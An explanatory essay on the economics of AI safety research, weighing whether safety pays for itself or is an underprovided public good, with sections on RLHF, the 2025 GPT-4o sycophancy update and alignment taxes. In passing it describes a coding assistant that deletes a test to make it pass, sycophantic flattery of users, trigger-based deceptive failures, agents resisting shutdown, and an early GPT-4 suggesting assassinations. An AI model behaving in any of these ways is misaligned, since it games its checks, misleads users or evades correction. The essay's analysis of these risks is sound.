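# Whether AI safety research pays for itself or is an underprovided public good

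## The two claims and the economics behind them

AI safety research is work to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. Universities, government institutes and charities do some of it. Developers, meaning companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train large general-purpose AI models, also do some and pay for it themselves.

People disagree about whether AI developers have reason to do enough safety research. One view is that the research pays for itself, because customers want systems that behave well and a developer with better-behaved systems sells more. The other is that it is an underprovided public good. Rivals copy the results and the public benefits from the lower risk without either paying for the research, so developers do less of it than would be best for everyone together. Governments can leave most safety research to competition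 if the first view is right, but if the second is, somebody has to fund the research, require it or get developers to agree on it.

Both claims can be true, because a firm can earn a good return on the safety research it buys and still buy too little of it. Explaining why requires some economics from the 1950s and 1960s, and a distinction between the quite different kinds of goods that the word "safety" covers.

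### Kinds of safety research

Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developer and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to get a failing test to pass. A misaligned assistant deletes the test instead of repairing the program. One common alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to give answers that people prefer.

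Robustness research keeps good behaviour from breaking down under odd or hostile input. A model that refuses to write a fraudulent bank email in English should also refuse in Zulu. Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations, for instance to find out whether the model carries a signal that marks a conversation as a test. Evaluation measures what a system can do and tends to do. For example, testers check before release whether it could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Safeguards against misuse often sit outside the model, as when a second, smaller program reads each request and blocks any that ask for help making a nerve agent.

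A company that buys the coding assistant wants it to leave the company's tests in place. This is part of reliability, which means consistently doing what was asked without causing other damage, and customers notice when a system lacks it. The same company gains very little from the nerve agent filter, which mostly protects people who have never used the product.

### Public goods, externalities and Samuelson's condition

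A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how well these terms fit AI, starting with the four possible combinations. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Ocean fish are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them, so Blomquist and colleagues call them a common good. An academic journal is a club good because any number of people can read it, but the publisher can require a subscription. A stable climate is a public good because one country's benefit from it does not reduce another's, and no country can be excluded.

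Few things are pure public goods. In the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, James Buchanan gives the orthodox definition, under which a single unit serves every member of the community equally and serving an extra consumer costs nothing. He calls this definition "highly restrictive".

Paul Samuelson worked out in 1954 how much of such a good a society should have. His article ran to two and a half pages, as Michael Pickhardt recounts in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), and spoke of "collective consumption goods". With bread, each buyer eats a different loaf and goes on buying until one more loaf is worth no more to that buyer than its price. With a public good everybody uses the same unit. The value of one more unit is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each person, and the efficient supply is the quantity at which

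MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MB is each person's marginal benefit (the benefit of one more unit) and MC is the marginal cost. Take three towns on a river that could raise their shared flood wall by a metre. The metre costs 5 and is worth 3, 2 and 1 to the towns. No town will build it alone, yet the towns together value it at 6, so the wall should rise. A town that waits for its neighbours to pay is free-riding. Underprovision means a supply below the point that Samuelson's condition picks out.

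An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II*, gives the example of a paper mill whose waste raises costs for a water treatment plant on the same river. The mill does not bear those costs, so it makes too much paper and sells it too cheaply. A.C. Pigou, who developed this analysis, recommended a tax equal to the damage. When an activity benefits outsiders, people do too little of it, and the Pigouvian remedy is a subsidy.

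The typical external benefit of research is a knowledge spillover, which occurs when others use a firm's findings without paying. Spillovers raise the social return to research (what it earns for everyone, including the firm) without changing the private return (what it earns for the firm alone). The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) makes the case for public support in these terms. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that its maker can capture. The textbook chapter *Why the Private Sector Under Invests in Innovation* reports that studies put this share between a third and a half. Those figures are for innovation in general, and the share for AI safety work could be quite different.

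### Why firms underinvest in basic research

Richard Nelson addressed the question in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), written while he worked at the RAND Corporation. Basic research aims at understanding, and it produces results that nobody planned. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak strain of cholera. The birds fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste them, Pasteur later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, so he redirected his research to find out why.

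A firm with a narrow range of products can sell very little of what it learns from basic research. A firm with many product lines has a better chance of selling its findings, and Nelson expected such firms to do most of industry's basic research. Even these firms face long delays and high risk, and they usually cannot charge for the later research by others that gives a basic finding much of its value.

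Nelson also argued that when firms do some basic research for profit, this is evidence that there is too little of it, an inference that bears directly on the dispute about AI. A profit-seeking laboratory adds research until the last dollar spent brings it back only a dollar. If outsiders also gain from that last dollar, it is worth more to society than it costs, so society should want more research. This assumes that research is much the same whoever does it and that outsiders still gain from the last dollar spent. Nelson granted that basic research is not uniform in this way and that the inference is therefore not airtight.

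Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated invention as the production of information. He argued that a free enterprise economy would underinvest in it because it is risky, because inventors can capture only part of its value, and because information has increasing returns in use.

Research is risky because nobody can predict its output from its inputs, and that risk discourages companies from doing it. Insurance would normally cover such a risk, but a company insured against the failure of its research would have less reason to make it succeed. The best private substitute Arrow could find was a large corporation with many small projects, which in effect insures itself.

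Information is also hard to own. Any buyer can reproduce it at little or no cost and compete with the seller. Using it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Selling it is difficult too, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they have it for nothing. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that even a failed sale can give something away, because a vague idea of what a reputable seller has discovered can be worth money to a firm in the same line of business. For an AI developer, learning that a rival has solved some training problem would be such a hint.

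Patents solve only part of the problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that property should pay the discoverer. A second inventor who tests related metals because of the first result should also pay, and so should everyone who profits from the second inventor's work. No patent office could keep track of everyone who owes payment.

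Research has increasing returns in use because a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. Once the finding exists, its efficient price is therefore only the cost of passing it on, and at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. A firm that manages to charge more keeps some people from using a finding they could have had at no further cost to anyone. Arrow concluded that underinvestment would be worse for more basic research, because basic findings serve mainly as inputs to other research, where charging is hardest.

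Good legal protection would not close the gap entirely. Arrow considered an inventor who cuts an industry's unit cost and can charge any royalty he likes. If the saving is moderate, the product's price stays the same and the inventor collects the whole realised benefit, but if the saving is large, the most profitable royalty lets the price fall and consumers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively interpreted this as a bias against major inventions.

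In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, written half a century later, Nelson (2006) admits that he was wrong to think that basic science could not be patented and to picture basic researchers as indifferent to practical use. His study of the transistor had shown him that research could be both deep and practical, and he names computer science among the fields where this is normal. Much safety research looks like this. An engineer who wants to know why a model invents citations is both fixing a product and working on a scientific puzzle, and revenue from the product may pay for the science. The Nelson and Arrow argument therefore applies strongly to a theory of how trained systems come to have goals, but weakly to a repair that works in only one company's product.

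### Three goods under one name

"Safety" can mean three things, each with different economics. It can mean knowledge of how to make AI systems behave, a safer product that a customer buys like any other, or a lower risk for everyone, including people who have never used an AI system.

A published paper on how to train a model to flatter its users less is a public good. Any competitor can read it, and reading it does not use it up. This is only because the developer chose to publish it. Until then, the developer could decide who had access to the knowledge. Readers also need chips, money and skilled staff to use the paper, and Blomquist and colleagues note that all of these are rival and excludable.

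Some developers' staff test models with a secret set of attack prompts, which are messages that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The set resembles a club good that a few trusted companies could share, because copying it costs nothing and the developer can restrict access, but unlike a journal it loses value as it spreads. Attackers who obtain the prompts can use them, and a developer that trains a model on them will get a good test score even though the model may still fail on new ones. Arrow's rule that existing information should circulate freely is therefore wrong for these prompts, which are useful partly because few people have them.

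A safety-trained model sold by subscription is closer to a private good, like bread. The developer can cut off anyone who stops paying, and computing time used to answer one customer is not available for another. The training makes the model invent fewer facts and mistakenly delete fewer files, and subscribers may well pay extra for that. But it also provides a public good by making the model refuse to help poisoners, which protects strangers who pay nothing for it.

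| | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety paper | No | Not once it is out | Public |
| Secret attack prompts | Not among a few testers, but wide release spoils them | Yes | Club |
| Subscription to a safety-trained model | Yes, in computing time | Yes | Private |
| Lower risk of a disaster | No | No | Public |

The claim that safety research is a public good is true of some of its results but not others. Lower risk is the only result that stays public whatever the developer does. The developer decides whether to make its knowledge public, but even if it keeps that knowledge secret, it may still lower the risk for everyone by building it into a product.

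### How the Oxford and Carnegie paper uses the label

The fullest attempt to apply the public-good label to AI is a 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues. Its sixteen authors include researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They make the standard argument that safety may be underprovided because companies pay the whole cost of safety measures but cannot capture the whole benefit, and because each company or country can rely on the efforts of others. They add that safety knowledge tends to spread even where its owners try to restrict it, since AI researchers have long shared their work in open preprints and open-source software.

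Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good from the tools for providing it. In the version that concerns technical safety, the good is "safe and controllable AI systems" and the tools include testing frameworks and verification protocols. The good can be public even if the tools are not, so safety can still be a public good when companies keep many of their methods to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues also give six other versions, in which the good is scientific understanding, the capacity to govern AI, development infrastructure, human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, or beneficial AI systems, and they decline to say which version is best.

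Blomquist and colleagues' main hesitation is that safety and capability are entangled. Some safety measures also make systems more capable, and some need capable systems to work at all. Governments that compete over AI may then prefer not to share a safety technique, even though sharing it would make everyone safer. Blomquist and colleagues do not dwell on what this means for private investment, but developers have a commercial reason to pay for techniques that make a model both safer and more useful. This supports the claim that safety research is profitable and weakens the claim that it is a public good.

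Blomquist and colleagues also worry that talk of a shared global good could dilute the responsibility of the few companies and states with the most power over the outcome. They borrow the idea of a "privileged group" from the economist Mancur Olson, meaning an actor with so much at stake that it will supply a public good whether or not anyone else helps. They have states in mind, but a developer with a large enough business to lose could be in the same position, which is roughly what people mean when they call safety a private asset.

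The paper is conceptual and draws its lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. It says that markets "may" underprovide safety. A notice with the long author list says that not all the authors agree with every point, and Carnegie's page for the paper states that the institution takes no position.

### When both claims are true

A small example shows how research can pay for itself and still be underprovided. Suppose each unit of safety research costs a developer $4 million, and the marginal unit brings it 10 − q million dollars, where q is the number of units, so earlier units are worth more than later ones. The developer buys until 10 − q = 4, which is 6 units. It spends $24 million and gains $42 million, so the research pays for itself, with a profit of $18 million.

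Suppose that outsiders gain 6 − 0.5q from the marginal unit. Samuelson's condition adds the two benefits together:

(10 − q) + (6 − 0.5q) = 4, so q = 8.

The developer stops at 6 units, although going to 8 would reduce its profit by 2 and benefit outsiders by 5, for a net gain of 3.

Change one number. Let outsiders gain 6 − q, so that their benefit fades faster:

(10 − q) + (6 − q) = 4, so q = 6.

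The best quantity is now the amount the developer buys anyway. Outsiders still receive 18 in total without paying, as much as the developer's own profit, but there is no underprovision because their marginal gain has fallen to zero at the sixth unit.

| | Outsiders gain 6 − 0.5q | Outsiders gain 6 − q |
|---|---|---|
| Units the developer buys | 6 | 6 |
| Developer's profit | 18 | 18 |
| Outsiders' total gain at 6 units | 27 | 18 |
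| Outsiders' marginal gain at 6 units | 3 | 0 |
| Best quantity | 8 | 6 |

*Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 1962) argues that an external effect calls for correction only if it is Pareto-relevant, meaning that the people it affects could pay for a change and leave everyone better off. Kiesling, in the Knowledge Problem essay, gives the example of a gardener whose front garden delights the street. The externality is relevant if a neighbour who values the flowers could pay the gardener $20 to plant more. It is irrelevant if the gardener has already planted every flower worth planting, because the payment would not change the garden.

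In the example where outsiders gain 6 − 0.5q, paying the developer any amount between 2 and 5 for the two missing units would leave both sides better off. A handful of firms might arrange this, but if the outsiders are several billion people, each can wait for the others to pay, and the bargain does not happen. Where outsiders gain 6 − q, there is no bargain to make, and a subsidy would at best reward the developer for work it had already decided to do.

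Which pattern fits probably depends on the kind of safety research. Work on keeping a coding assistant from wrecking files also helps people who rely on the customer's software, but a customer who wants the problem fixed may push the developer to do nearly all the work that anyone else would want. By contrast, customers may be satisfied with a modest effort to keep a model from helping to start an epidemic, while further work would still be worth a great deal to everyone else.

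Research can attract large private spending and still be underprovided. The forum post *R&D is a huge externality, so why do markets do so much* puts American research and development spending at $463 billion a year from the private sector and $138 billion from the public sector, and argues that the total is still well below the best level. The online magazine Cato Unbound, in a debate on public funding of science, describes an economic model in which industry researchers recoup some of their costs, so some research happens, but the market price leaves out the help that each finding gives to all later research. Neither the size of a developer's safety budget nor a list of outsiders who benefit can therefore settle whether safety research is underprovided. In a comment on Buchanan's work quoted in Liberty Fund's *Externalities and Public Expenditure Theory*, Geoffrey Brennan emphasizes the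 extent of a market failure "rather than its mere presence".

The example treats all units of safety research as identical, so whatever the developer buys for its customers also meets outsiders' needs. This is Nelson's condition of uniformity again, and it is doubtful for AI. If all 6 of the developer's units go into politeness and accuracy, outsiders who fear an epidemic get very little, and the shortfall is larger than the one calculated.

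### What each claim has to assume

The claim that safety research is a private asset, and that the market can therefore look after it, rests on four premises:

1. Buyers value safety enough to pay for it or to change supplier over it.
2. Buyers can recognise it, so that a developer with a safer system can prove the point and a developer with a less safe one cannot fake it.
3. The developer captures the value, and does not lose it to rivals who copy the method.
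4. The safety that buyers pay for is the safety that society needs.

The claim that safety research is an underprovided public good rests on three:

1. People other than the developer and its customers benefit.
2. Those people do not pay.
3. Their unpaid benefit persists at the margin, after the developer has done all that it finds profitable.

Most of these premises can be true together. If buyers value safety, can recognise it and pay enough to cover its cost, the research pays for itself, and every premise on the public-good list can still hold. The two lists conflict over how much of the value the developer captures. A developer can profit while capturing only part of it, as the one in the example does while outsiders gain 27 for free. If the developer captured all the value, no unpaid benefit would remain and the public-good claim would fail. People who argue that healthy sales show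 an adequate supply of safety therefore need evidence that the developer captures nearly all the value, or that outsiders would gain little from research beyond what the developer funds.

The private-asset claim needs its fourth premise even if the others hold. If buyers valued safety, recognised it and paid in full for what they got, but what they got was a dependable assistant, the market would still underprovide the protection from catastrophe that everyone else needs.

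## Commercial returns to reliability and alignment work

RLHF is the best evidence that safety research can pay for itself. It came out of research on misalignment and is now a standard step in building commercial AI models. It should therefore be the safety research most likely to satisfy the four premises of the private-asset claim.

### From safety research to product

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg. A system given a crude formula will optimise that formula instead of doing what its designers wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues linked this difficulty to concern about misalignment between people's values and the objectives of AI systems in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*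 (2017). They worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

They replaced the formula with a person's choices. A contractor watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. With scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

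P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

If two options score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person will choose the first is about 73%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one will beat the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions best fit the recorded choices. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person had picked at random. The original system then practised with the reward model's score as its reward.

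The reward model scored most of the system's behavior, so people had to give feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet rather than do what a user asks. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who worked on both projects. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were part of a web page.

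In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, most of which they had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to prompts that came mainly from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

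The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (plus or minus 3 points), and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information in the source text, InstructGPT's answers contained invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3's 41%. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, though the researchers recovered most of the loss.

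The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had, spending more on alignment was a better use of money than training larger models.

The comparison with GPT-3 probably favours InstructGPT somewhat, because most of the test prompts came from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT, and OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to follow instructions. But contractors who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

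In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the default in its API. It described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Nearly all large developers have since adopted RLHF or a variant in which an AI model supplies some of the ratings.

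### Alignment windfalls and negative taxes

An alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Some writers on AI safety, generalising from RLHF, point out that this tax can be negative, because a model that does what people ask is a better product. They also use the term "alignment windfalls" for investments that a company expects to help align much more powerful systems in future and to raise its own profits within 3 to 12 months. Several of these writers work at companies that build AI products, so they have some relevant experience but also a stake in the conclusion.

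One example of alignment work with commercial value is a research assistant for scientists that divides each question into small steps and lets the user check every step. Scientists want to check the answers because they stake their reputations on them, and a system that works in checkable steps is also easier to supervise. Tools that show what happens inside a model may also have commercial value, since engineers can use them to find ordinary bugs as well as signs of deception. Advocates compare alignment to solar power, which cost about $100 a watt in the 1970s and is now often the cheapest source of electricity.

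Few of these advocates claim that the market will ensure safety without help. They accept that some research costs money and brings no early return, such as work on models that behave well until some trigger appears. A company that cares only about its model's performance in familiar conditions has no need to find such triggers. The advocates also expect start-ups to plan only a month or two ahead and to keep any windfall secret as long as possible. Many want regulation or government money for neglected alignment research, which wouldn't be needed if competition already produced enough of that research.

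### What customers reward

Customers have good reason to value reliability, especially in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A user who notices a chatbot's wrong answer loses a minute, but a coding agent's mistake can delete a company's database. As agents do more of the work, customers bear more of the damage and should be willing to pay more to avoid it.

The RLHF evidence covers people's preferences but not their willingness to pay. The InstructGPT raters were contractors who judged text without spending their own money. OpenAI's decision to make the models its default shows only that it expected customers to want them. This evidence does not establish how much extra a business would pay for an agent that deletes fewer files, or whether it would change supplier to get one.

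Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change in how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

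OpenAI's automated tests of the new version mostly came out well, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, but some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later said was the wrong call. In an earlier statement, which a user reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

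This is a problem for the claim that customers' preferences lead developers towards safety. OpenAI asked its users what they liked, gave them more of it, and ended up with a model that it considered a possible danger to their mental health. But the company corrected the mistake quickly, changing the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and starting to restore the previous version on Monday. User feedback was among the signals that led it to act, and it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. The correction probably came quickly because the flattery was so obvious, and a model that flattered people a little less might have kept its good ratings and stayed in ChatGPT.

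### Hidden quality

The second premise is that buyers can recognise a safer system. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but the argument also applies to AI agents.

Suppose that half the agents on sale are well aligned and worth $100 a month to a customer, while the rest are worth $40. The well-aligned agents cost $80 to supply, including a share of the alignment research, and the others cost $30. A customer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value of $70. At that price, a developer of well-aligned agents would lose $10 on every sale, so it leaves the market or cuts the research. Customers then expect the worse agent and pay at most $40, even though both they and the developer would have gained from a sale of the better one at $90.

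This applies more to rare failures than to everyday ones, which customers can detect fairly easily. A business can try a coding agent for a week and count the broken files. But if an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 tasks, a customer who tests it on 300 tasks has a 97% chance of never seeing it happen. The customer would need to test about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

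Reputation can give developers some incentive to prevent rare failures. With millions of users, somebody will run into a one-in-10,000 failure and complain in public. But reputation does not help with a failure that occurs only in circumstances that have not arisen yet, such as when an agent controls enough money or computing power to resist being shut down.

Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know the quality of their goods, an AI developer may not know how its own model would behave in untested situations. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests that both developers and outsiders can more easily tell when a system has become more useful than when its large-scale risks have fallen. The usual remedies for hidden quality, such as guarantees and independent certificates, therefore depend on research into how to measure that quality.

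Training on people's judgments can also make a model's answers look better than they are. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told their raters to reward humility. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed some possibilities, which a customer might mistake for a careful answer.

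### Who keeps the gains

A developer that applies RLHF to its own model keeps a good part of the benefit, because customers who want that model have to buy it from the developer. The benefit of inventing RLHF was harder to keep, because Christiano and colleagues published the method in 2017, Ouyang and colleagues published a detailed account of the commercial version in 2022, and rivals were free to learn from both. Once every developer uses a method, none can charge extra for it, although any that dropped it would lose customers.

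OpenAI gained a head start, but people disagree about how much RLHF contributed to it. Christiano defended his work on the method in a 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, claiming that RLHF was not very important to developers' profits at the time because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A reader replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.

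The reply is overstated because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free, public chat window. The $10 billion is a rough guess, not an estimate of OpenAI's profit. It includes the effect of a race between Google and Microsoft, so other companies would have spent much of it. If RLHF did set off that spending, its inventors captured only a small part of its economic effect.

In another comment on the post, a reader argues that profit alone would probably have produced RLHF, because John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would have done this or something equally good anyway. That may be right about the final step, but a nonprofit and a corporate research laboratory did the early work, about four and a half years before OpenAI made InstructGPT its default. This fits Richard Nelson's argument that firms find it hard to justify basic research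 because its returns are distant and uncertain. The success of RLHF is good evidence that companies will pay to apply a proven alignment method, but much weaker evidence that they will pay to find the next one.

### Commercial and public-interest alignment

The fourth premise is that buyers pay for the same kind of safety that society needs. Guest and colleagues, writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, question this premise. They argue that some alignment work mainly makes systems more useful, while other work mainly reduces the risk of large accidents and misuse. The two overlap a good deal, and one technique can serve both purposes. For example, developers can use RLHF to make a model write better summaries or refuse dangerous requests, depending on what the raters reward.

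GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, shows how much these purposes can differ. OpenAI first used RLHF to make the model as helpful as possible and only later to make it harmless. Guest and colleagues quote an outside tester who tried the version in between while pretending to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release this version. It was well aligned in the sense that it did what the user asked, and that made it more dangerous. InstructGPT had a milder form of the same problem. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

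Guest and colleagues give three reasons why companies are likely to neglect work that mainly reduces risk. Competition pushes them to spend on whatever gives them an advantage over rivals. Progress in reducing risk is hard to see. And a developer may keep much of the value its systems create while bearing a smaller share of the damage from a catastrophe, though Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to measure this.

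They therefore advise governments and charities to favour alignment work that reduces risk a lot relative to how much it increases usefulness. Possible examples are research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, detecting unusual behaviour, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Public money for work that mainly makes products more useful might just replace what companies would have spent anyway.

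OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that customer demand alone does not explain its safety priorities. In April 2025, the safety checks that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for made-up facts and deception served more to track progress than to block a launch. Based on demand alone, one would expect the opposite, because customers suffer from made-up facts every day. Fear of scandal or regulation, or the convictions of OpenAI's staff, could explain these priorities. Developers therefore do more about misuse than sales alone would justify, although we can't conclude from this whether they do enough.

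Alignment work can make things worse if a developer does only as much as serves its own interests. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley" problem. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $50 million and benefit customers by another $30 million. An accident would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would bear $200 million. If the chance of an accident is 30%, the developer's expected loss is $60 million, so it does not release the system. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 15%. The developer's expected loss falls to $30 million and it releases the system, but society's expected loss is $150 million, which exceeds the total benefit of $80 million. The release is good for society only if the chance of an accident is below 8%, and the developer has no commercial reason to wait for that.

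### Nielsen's argument

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, makes a broader claim about which safety work the market supplies. His subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task. He thinks the main danger is the power such systems would give their users, whether or not people keep control of the systems. The knowledge that produces new medicines could also reveal "recipes for ruin", his term for cheap and easy ways to kill a large part of humanity. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he points out that a perfectly obedient ASI could do enormous damage if it obeyed a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult.

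Even if one company aligns its model, other people can still build an unrestricted one or remove the safeguards from a freely available model. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

Nielsen calls alignment work "a form of market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because they need products that customers, governments and the press will accept. He thinks this leaves a serious shortage of the kinds of safety that no company can sell, above all protection against the spread of dangerous technology. He also believes alignment work brings the danger sooner, because RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed, and that success helped start a race to build ASI. He advises people who want to reduce the risk to work on governance, new institutions,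 defensive technology or a slowdown, and thinks it almost never makes sense for one more person to work on market-supplied safety.

In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript responding to criticisms of his essay. Some readers had thought he opposed aligning ASI at all. He replied that alignment is a means to safety and can do harm if people mistake it for the goal, much as a swimmer who trains only her arms may end up a worse swimmer. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the same institute, had objected that if one ASI comes to dominate the world, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answered that the market would still supply plenty of alignment work. He granted that this work might have made a single dominant ASI less likely even while bringing ASI closer, and he called the issue "genuinely very complicated". He also accepted that institutions have adapted to huge increases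 in destructive power before, but he thought it foolish to assume that they would adapt quickly enough this time.

Some of this depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet. Nielsen himself writes that thinking about ASI risk is still at the toy-model stage, and he cannot show that recipes for ruin exist. If Schulman's team would have built something like RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it sped up the race by less than he suggests.

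The economic part of the argument is useful even to someone who doubts the forecasts. If alignment work earns a company profit but puts everyone else in greater danger, it has a negative externality, like a paper mill's waste. Companies would then do too much of it, a possibility that neither the private-asset claim nor the public-good claim allows for.

Nielsen goes too far in treating nearly all alignment work as something the market will supply. He argues mainly from RLHF, which improves a product in ways that users notice within minutes. The research on power-seeking and model organisms that Guest and colleagues recommend is also alignment work, but it has no such appeal to customers. Nielsen is right that companies spend more on technical safety work as they grow, but the extra money could go mostly to work that helps sell products.

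### Research that passes all four premises

The table applies the four premises to five kinds of safety research. Its entries are judgments based on the evidence above, and some could change if buyers could better test what they buy.

| | Do buyers value it? | Can they recognise it? | Does the developer keep the value? | Is it the safety society needs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a product reliable in everyday tasks | Yes | Yes, by trying it | Mostly | Yes, for everyday harm |
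| Reducing flattery | Not always | If it is obvious | Mostly | Partly |
| Inventing general alignment methods | Yes, once they work | Only in later products | A head start | Depends on how developers use them |
| Preventing rare or deceptive failures | Yes | Hardly | Only if buyers believe the claims | More than buyers will pay for |
| Safeguards against catastrophic misuse | A little | Hardly | Little | More than buyers will pay for |

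Only work that makes a developer's own product more reliable in everyday tasks passes all four tests. It includes training a model to follow instructions, to invent fewer facts and to leave a customer's files alone. This category is large and should grow as businesses hand more work to AI agents. This work probably needs little public money.

Research on reducing flattery comes close to paying for itself, and would do so if users judged a chatbot by how well it had served them over several months. Research on rare failures could also come closer if someone found a way to measure the risk in advance, because businesses would pay to avoid an agent that might one day ruin them. Safeguards against catastrophic misuse are harder to fund through the market because most of the people they protect are not customers, and better information would not change that.

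## The alignment tax: what safety costs a developer

An alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with aligning a system. It can be negative, as it was for RLHF, and safety work with a negative tax pays for itself. Measuring the tax therefore helps show how far the claim that safety work is a private asset holds beyond everyday reliability.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* dates the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano said he might have to compromise if there was tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, he saw two ways to deal with the tax. People can get developers to accept it, for instance by persuading them one at a time or helping them agree to accept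 it together. Researchers can also reduce it, by making the leading algorithms easier to align or by advancing ones that are already easy to align.

### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while leading safety work at OpenAI, separates three costs.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. Researchers usually measure it as a drop in test scores, but Leike suggests measuring how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of the questions and one attempt at the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times as much computing power, so the tax is 30%. (Leike originally put this at 40%, and a reader corrected him.)

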